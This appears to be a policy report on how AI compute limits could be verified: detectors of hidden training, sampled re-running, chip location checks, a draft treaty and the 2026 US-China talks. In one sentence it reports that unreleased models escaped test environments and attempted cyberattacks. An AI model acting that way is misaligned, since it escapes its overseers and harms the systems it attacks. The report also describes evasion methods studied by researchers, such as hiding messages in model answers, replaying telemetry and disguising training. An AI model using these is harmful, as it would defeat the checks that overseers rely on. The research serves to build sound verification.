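An operator could also leak data through ordinary traffic by hiding messages in a model's answers to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that careful checking would still let through about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the operator controls every answer from a fully busy site.

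Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A cruder method is to slow the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still send text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code.

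Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses more doubt, because newer training methods can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites. In one project, computers at different sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

### Reading the power supply

Most of the 2026 experiments used power draw to try to distinguish training from inference. Each training step ends with a weight update, which inference doesn't have. The update mostly moves data and involves little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power.

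Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and six other readings. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Their software told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mistook about 3 per cent of the other work for training, so at a site that ran 10,000 non-training jobs, it might wrongly flag about 300.

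Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own detector with 20 kinds of disguise. They tested it on each kind after developing it with the other 19, to simulate an inspector facing a new one. It caught 92 per cent on average but only 43 per cent in the hardest case, where small updates to a model were mixed into a stream of ordinary inference.

The weak point is that the operator's own software passes on the readings, so the operator could record them during a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

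An inspector could avoid the problem by measuring the current from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. Using 930 five-second recordings, their detector could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen before.

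Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, again testing the detector on ones it had not been trained on. It caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which again mixed small updates into inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. When they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power, detection rose to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

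These detectors work only if their designers know what training looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what an H200 GPU did during its declared work and treated anything else as suspicious. In a day of test recordings, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

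One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be an excellent rate for a single chip, but a large site with 100,000 chips monitored the same way would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is far too little evidence to establish the rate, and the chip was idle for most of the recording. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless, such as a weather simulation.

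The recordings of declared work are another weakness. Kimpson found that an operator could keep the system from detecting the hardest disguise by secretly training for about 90 seconds during the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold. Inspectors would have to supervise these recordings closely and later run some disguised training themselves to check that the alarm still worked. The test also used a very small AI model on a single chip.

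A meter on a whole building would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using such a meter to detect this rhythm. The simulated meter identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

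The best disguise tested was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the meter detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. But the power readings were all simulated, and the main simulations assumed that no equipment between the chips and the meter smoothed out the rhythm in power use.

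### Re-running part of the work

Sensors can show that an operator was training a model, but not which model or on what data. To check this, inspectors can repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. This would reveal whether the operator had trained a model other than the declared one or used prohibited data. The inspectors' computers need the model, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust that those computers won't leak them.

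Repeating a whole training run would double its cost, so inspectors would check a sample. Suppose the operator divides the record of a run into 10,000 segments and the inspectors choose 1 per cent of them, or 100, at random. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, each choice has a chance of 1 − *f* of being honest. The chance that all *n* chosen segments are honest is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

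P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1 per cent of the segments false, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Segments in the run | Segments checked (1%) | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | If 1% are false | If 10% are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detecting false records depends more on the number of segments checked than on the share. Cutting the run into shorter segments improves the odds without extra computation, as long as the same fraction of them is false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting false records if 0.1 per cent of the records were false, however much data the site handled. If a violation needs only one false segment, though, checking 1 per cent of the run gives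 a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that the operator hands over hashes of the records before learning which segments the inspectors will check, and that the inspectors choose segments at random. It also assumes that re-running a segment always exposes a false record and always matches an accurate one.

The last assumption is a problem because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs on different chips even with the same input and random seed. If 1 per cent of honest segments failed to match, 100 checks would produce at least one false alarm 63 per cent of the time. An honest operator would then look just as suspicious as one who had falsified 1 per cent of the run.

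One solution is to tolerate small differences, though any tolerance leaves an operator some room to cheat. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, describes a statistical test of whether harmless rounding could explain the difference between the claimed output and the repeated one.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that much of the tolerance may be unnecessary. Repeated inference gave exactly the same result when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the batch size (how many requests a chip handles together) stayed the same. Recording the batch size takes one extra number per step. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

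Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly predicted the results of four kinds of Nvidia chip, so inspectors might not need the same hardware as the operator. The largest test was one full pass through a small model. Exact matching would also stop most of the leakage through the network gateway, because hiding a message in a model's answers would change them. All this work concerned inference, however, and repeating part of a training run on thousands of chips is a bigger job. Checking 1 per cent of a run on 100,000 chips would take the equivalent of 1,000 chips for as long as the original run.

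Re-running can confirm that the declared work took place, but the same chips might have done other work as well. Power readings can limit how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the largest amount of hidden computing that a given energy bill could conceal. Leaving out uncertainty about cooling and idle power, the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity is at most

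*h*(*b* − *a*)/*c*

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work might need as little as *a* or as much as *b* units of energy per operation, and the hidden work needs at least *c*. The operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, claims that it was expensive, and spends the difference on hidden work. (The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.)

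Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 0.5, *a* is 0.8, *b* is 1.2 and *c* is 0.5. The operator could then hide work equal to up to 40 per cent of capacity. If inspectors re-ran the declared work and found that it needed between 0.98 and 1.02 units, that limit would fall to 4 per cent.

Measurements on Nvidia's A100 showed the same pattern. Using power readings alone, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator faced the tightest restrictions, hidden work could still equal up to 5.9 per cent of capacity.

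A very large site could still hide a lot of computation under that limit. If the same limit applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days, but reaching 10^27 would take more than five years. As with satellites, a high threshold would be much easier to enforce than a low one.

### Checking where a chip is

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the area. The check would reveal a chip's rough location, and so would show if somebody had moved it to another country, but it would not reveal what the chip was computing.

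*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is again the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reply. Someone who extracted the key could move the chip and leave another device in its place to sign the replies.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes many parts of a chip try to update the same counter at the same time, and uses the order in which they finish as a fingerprint. In tests on 24 H200s, it identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run and every time from two runs.

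Each run took about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the signal delays. A cheater who found a way to run the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres over optical fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger. They have also yet to show that fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature, and remain unique among far more than 24 chips.

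### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can start without new technology. They could count the chips at a declared site, install cameras to make sure that none were removed, and return at short notice. This would reveal missing or undeclared chips, but not what the chips were doing. Inspectors would also see the layout of the site, which a government might want to keep secret at a military data centre.

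Interviews can reveal what sensors miss, such as why a project exists or who ordered it. Inspectors would question staff separately and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from scientists who defected. Whistleblowers can also reveal trade or military secrets unrelated to a violation, so Baker and colleagues propose confidential channels with a narrow remit.

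These methods might work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in a country with a free press and independent courts would risk less by reporting a violation than one in a police state. The more open country might therefore worry that only its own violations would come to light. The methods also do not suit small projects, which a few loyal people could keep secret.

### Where the surveys disagree

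Three surveys, all desk analyses, rate many of the same methods. Scher and Thiergart dated theirs November 2024 and circulated it more widely in June 2025. Baker and colleagues followed in July 2025, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. The third, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. Its "near-term" rating means a method needs engineering but no basic research, and "needs research" means it has no working prototype.

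| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security functions in chips | Existing chips may not resist a powerful state | Some already common; severe security problems | Needs research for use in treaties |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | One version could be designed and tested in under two years | Some versions suit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware | Needs research |
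| Recognising work from power and similar signals | Probably difficult against a state | Suits existing chips; unsolved technical problems | Deployable now if operators cooperate |
| Re-running declared work | Needs a data centre that all sides trust | Needs secure computers and tests for faked code and data | Needs research |
| Location from signal delay | Probably needs better chip security | Not rated separately | Near-term |
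| Inspections | Usable immediately | Not rated separately | Deployable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Among the readiest; effectiveness unclear | Not covered |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart consider a powerful state, while the more optimistic ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* apply to companies that cooperate. The same paper noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether detectors of AI training still work when the training is deliberately disguised. Several of the experiments tested this later that year, but the researchers devised the disguises themselves and had far fewer resources than a government.

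Time estimates for hardware differ partly because they cover different projects. Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate is for a device that technicians could attach to existing chips. The longer estimate, of up to eight years, includes the time it would take for new chips to replace the old ones.

### Old chips, inference and untrusted devices

Millions of chips already in use lack the security functions that a treaty would need. Baker and colleagues accept that some might have to be replaced but expect that network taps and sensors could monitor many of the rest. The power experiments support this, since they worked on chips that Nvidia had not designed for inspection. Inspectors would still have to reach the chips and protect the equipment from tampering, which would take a lot of work at a site with 100,000 chips.

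Several of the methods cover inference, which is all an army needs to use a finished model in the field. Kimpson's system raises an alarm for any undeclared work, and exact re-running has so far worked only for inference. These methods partly answer the objection that checks on training are not enough if much of the danger comes from inference. Small-scale use is harder to detect, because most of the methods are designed for large sites and a finished model may need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues think that chip functions and network taps might confirm that a model never leaves monitored hardware, but the other layers would probably miss small-scale use.

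The hardest objection concerns who makes the monitoring devices. China would probably not trust an American chip to report on Chinese data centres, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip for back doors gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

The gateway does not need a chip that both sides trust. Each side supplies its own processors, and simple glass splitters copy the light in the cables so that each can check what the other's devices send. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them.

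Power sensors are simpler, but the operator would have to trust whoever reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design and even the weights of AI models, so an inspector's probe could also be used to spy. A slow meter on the building's main supply would probably reveal much less, but the only evidence that it can detect large training runs comes from simulations.

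## Draft agreements and talks between the United States and China

Even with better monitoring devices, governments would still have to agree on what to limit, who may inspect and what happens to a cheater. Researchers have drafted detailed answers to these questions, though governments have agreed on much less. The presidents of the United States and China met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI, but none of the reported terms limits chips or data centres.

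### Which chips and training runs a draft treaty would cover

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of 15 articles with a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with today's methods. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce it, their draft bans all large training runs and puts the necessary hardware under inspection, possibly for decades. They concede that there is no political will for this.

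An Executive Council would run the system. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to its decisions. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The treaty would cover any set of chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two such servers would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would put all 24 chips under the treaty. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

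The draft's memory limit closes a gap that Nvidia exploited in the American export rules. If the draft set only a speed limit, it would not cover a room with 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, so the draft would cover a room with as few as 14.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
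| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An owner within the chip limit could therefore pass the lower training limit unnoticed, but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

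A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is very low. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, was about 500 times bigger, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Sites too small for satellites to find could easily reach it, so enforcing the draft depends on knowing where nearly all the chips are.

### Declared sites and monitored factories

Each country would have 120 days to move its covered chips to declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Private owners would keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

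The deadline looks optimistic. At least 10,000 data centres may be large enough to hold 100 H100s, and the draft would cover sites with as few as 17. Scher and colleagues think that governments could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty with those below 100. For the smaller sites they would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and the police, which would work only where the government wants to find the chips.

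They also describe a slower timetable that starts with the largest sites. It would suit inspectors better but give a cheater more time to hide things.

Inspectors would track new chips from processor and memory factories to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap the world's annual output to keep any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

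The trade rules would reverse much of current American policy. Normally, members could buy AI chips from one another and non-members could not buy them at all, so China would gain access to the chips that Washington now withholds. Every transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The draft also restricts research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them.

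Under these terms China would get chips and give up much of its chance to build a rival industry. This is at least a real exchange, but Beijing's limits on imports of American chips suggest it would rather build the industry.

### Inspections and penalties

Inspectors would stay at declared sites permanently and combine methods such as cameras, power readings and re-running declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Sensitive sites, including military ones, could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might find this unfair.

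The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. However, the Council must approve every inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

This is a serious weakness, because those two countries have most of the chips. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a much stronger rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Under the draft, the United States and China would also monitor each other with their own intelligence agencies, which might find a secret site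 but could not get inspectors inside.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The commentary cites the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents.

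Leaving would be expensive too, because a country would first have to remove or disable its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would also have to give a year's notice.

Such penalties might deter a small state, but they are much less credible between two nuclear powers, either of which could block a Council finding against itself. The injured side could still act alone, but its most realistic response would be to resume training. Force against countries outside the treaty is also hard to justify, because they would have made no commitments and the draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many international lawyers reject.

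### A pause button and a threat

Other authors have proposed looser limits or a different route to a deal. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system that governments could use to halt training above a threshold temporarily. Its controls fall into three groups:

- technical limits, such as chips that stop after a set number of operations or cannot join a larger cluster;
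- tracking of chips, materials and customers;
- legal limits on how many chips companies make and export.

The proposal compares enforcement to taxation. Employers withhold income tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, limits built into chips would prevent most violations, and auditors would check supply chains and computer logs for the rest.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not settle on a threshold but mention figures common in regulatory proposals, such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, whereas the draft treaty starts at 16. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed, so the limit on clusters would do little to enforce the limit on training runs.

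An expert panel would lower the threshold when a new model matched an older one on tests of a wide range of AI abilities while using less computation. This is more practical than trying to predict which abilities will be dangerous, but the panel can react only after somebody has trained the more efficient model.

The two proposals are not independent evidence that such a system would work. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from the 2024 survey by Scher and Thiergart, and Scher also helped write the draft treaty.

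Neither proposal explains how to get a reluctant government to negotiate. Salib and Simon Goldstein focus on this problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development if it would be permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious target is China's supply of computing power.

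They wrote shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, following incidents in which unreleased models escaped test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A mutual slowdown therefore had support within the American industry, which would bear much of the burden.

Washington has already imposed most of the restrictions it could threaten, which weakens the threat, although cutting off China's remaining access to rented computing power abroad could still hurt it. For the plan to work, Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would lift its restrictions after a deal, which is hard when American policy on chip sales has changed so often.

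### Objections and replies

The draft treaty would limit its members' sovereignty. Foreign inspectors would work permanently inside private and government data centres. More unusually, the United States and China could amend the treaty for all members, because amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed. Other members could only make recommendations. A government that disliked a change could leave, but it would have to give up its covered chips.

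Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly and admit more members later. They also expect the United States and China to dominate any AI agreement in practice. The design might appeal to both governments for these reasons, but they don't explain why India or France would accept it.

A freeze could make the American lead in computing power permanent. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts American computing power at 9 to 12 times China's. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column from May 2026, reports that an American visitor to Beijing mentioned nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow as a model. His Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Chinese wariness of a deal is understandable, but one anecdote is weak evidence of government policy.

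Americans could make the opposite complaint, that they would lose their lead. The draft's commentary lists this as a drawback, since both countries would face the same ceiling on new training. But each country could keep running its existing models on its existing chips, which favours the United States.

Supporters of the treaty reply that a race could kill everyone, so stopping it matters more than who is ahead. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. A government might accept second place for a while if it shares this estimate, but it has little reason to if it considers the danger remote.

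**Harm to civilian computing.** A university with three eight-chip servers would have to declare them. Unless exempt, a hospital that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that existing AI services could continue and factories could keep making chips for permitted uses. They accept that the treaty would prevent better general-purpose models, since that is its purpose.

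If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a limit equivalent to 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than a single chip after three to stay equally strict. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as hardware. Its commentary describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea but necessary here. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The leading companies had perhaps 5,000 such researchers in 2025, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape attention.

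Limits on hardware would delay AI development by only a few years unless governments also slowed the research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe, because the AI of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by itself. By December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described self-improving AI as central to the American debate on chip controls. If finished models can do much of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what the models do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder.

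A former State Department specialist on arms control with Russia, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit, said that the Chinese government has long wanted talks on AI safety but is unlikely to make and keep strong commitments. The draft treaty is designed for such distrust. It relies on inspections, with each side assuming that the other will hide chips, which makes the veto on challenge inspections a more serious problem.

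### What the presidents agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, and the chips Washington had licensed for sale did not ship (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

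The United States and China did agree to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls both "Super Intelligence" projects. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the wording does not mean that the two governments agreed on anything about superintelligence in the draft treaty's sense.

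Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

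According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct way to raise the alarm. After the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. A longer Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, does not use that phrase, so it is uncertain whether the governments used it or what it covers.

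Reuters reports one specific term from Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts a narrower understanding that Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The newer term covers more weapons but is vaguer. A commander might satisfy it by approving a thousand-drone attack and then letting the drones choose their own targets. Bessent described no way to check compliance, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a human or a computer had made the decision.

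| Meeting | Reported terms on AI | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | None signed | Licensed chips did not ship |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | No reported limit |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military operations; possibly "minimum guardrails" | Export rules tightened three days earlier |

All the reported terms concern how the two governments behave and communicate. The governments continued to handle chips through trade and export policy. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reported that the United States tightened its rules on Chinese use of overseas data centres just before the Shenzhen meeting. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the leaders greeted each other warmly, but their disputes over AI chips and export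 controls remained.

Bessent made the same distinction. He described the military agreement as unrelated to competition and treated the limit on which Nvidia chips China may buy as a separate decision by Trump. The new US–China Board of Trade is not a forum for negotiating over AI chips either, because it handles goods that neither government considers sensitive.

Starting with conduct makes sense because a hotline does not require either side to give up computing power or accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues list a hotline among the steps that governments could take immediately. They also list chip tracking, which the summits apparently did not address.

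Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to take up unfinished business on tariffs. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely settle somewhere between using chip controls as a bargaining tool with China and enforcing them firmly. Using them to bargain could bring chips into the talks, but a deal to sell China more chips would loosen existing limits.

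### How much verification is enough

The United States and the Soviet Union once came close to a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and eventually came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, and believed American officials had privately indicated that this would be enough.

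Khrushchev saw inspections as a cover for spying, while Kennedy needed a number of inspections that the Senate would accept. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed tests underground.

The number of inspections matters less than how many suspicious places there are and how many of them the cheater is using. Suppose that intelligence agencies flag 200 buildings in a country as possible secret data centres. Inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always exposes a violation. The chance of finding at least one hidden site in a year is then:

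| Inspections a year | One hidden site | Ten hidden sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 31% |
| 20 | 10% | 66% |

Under the draft treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year, a single hidden site would have a 59 per cent chance of going undetected for five years. If better intelligence cut the list to 40 buildings, the same 20 inspections would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the site in any given year. Before 1963, the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded partly for this reason, as scientists got better at recognising earthquakes.

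Whether a 10 per cent chance is enough depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. Scher and colleagues' reasoning implies that one successful secret project would be a disaster, so a treaty to prevent superintelligence needs far more certainty than the test ban did.

Governments could instead follow the approach of the 1963 nuclear test ban and limit only what they can see, for instance by banning training runs that need a site large enough for satellites to find. But after the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests than it had before. AI developers could similarly move to smaller sites and more efficient methods.

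The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1974 and agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990, two years after each side had measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment with chips. Each country would run some agreed work and some disguised training in one of its civilian data centres, and let the other side try to tell them apart with its instruments. Neither country would have to accept a limit first. The testing methods that Bessent wants to share could include this kind of trial, but no report of the summits mentions one.
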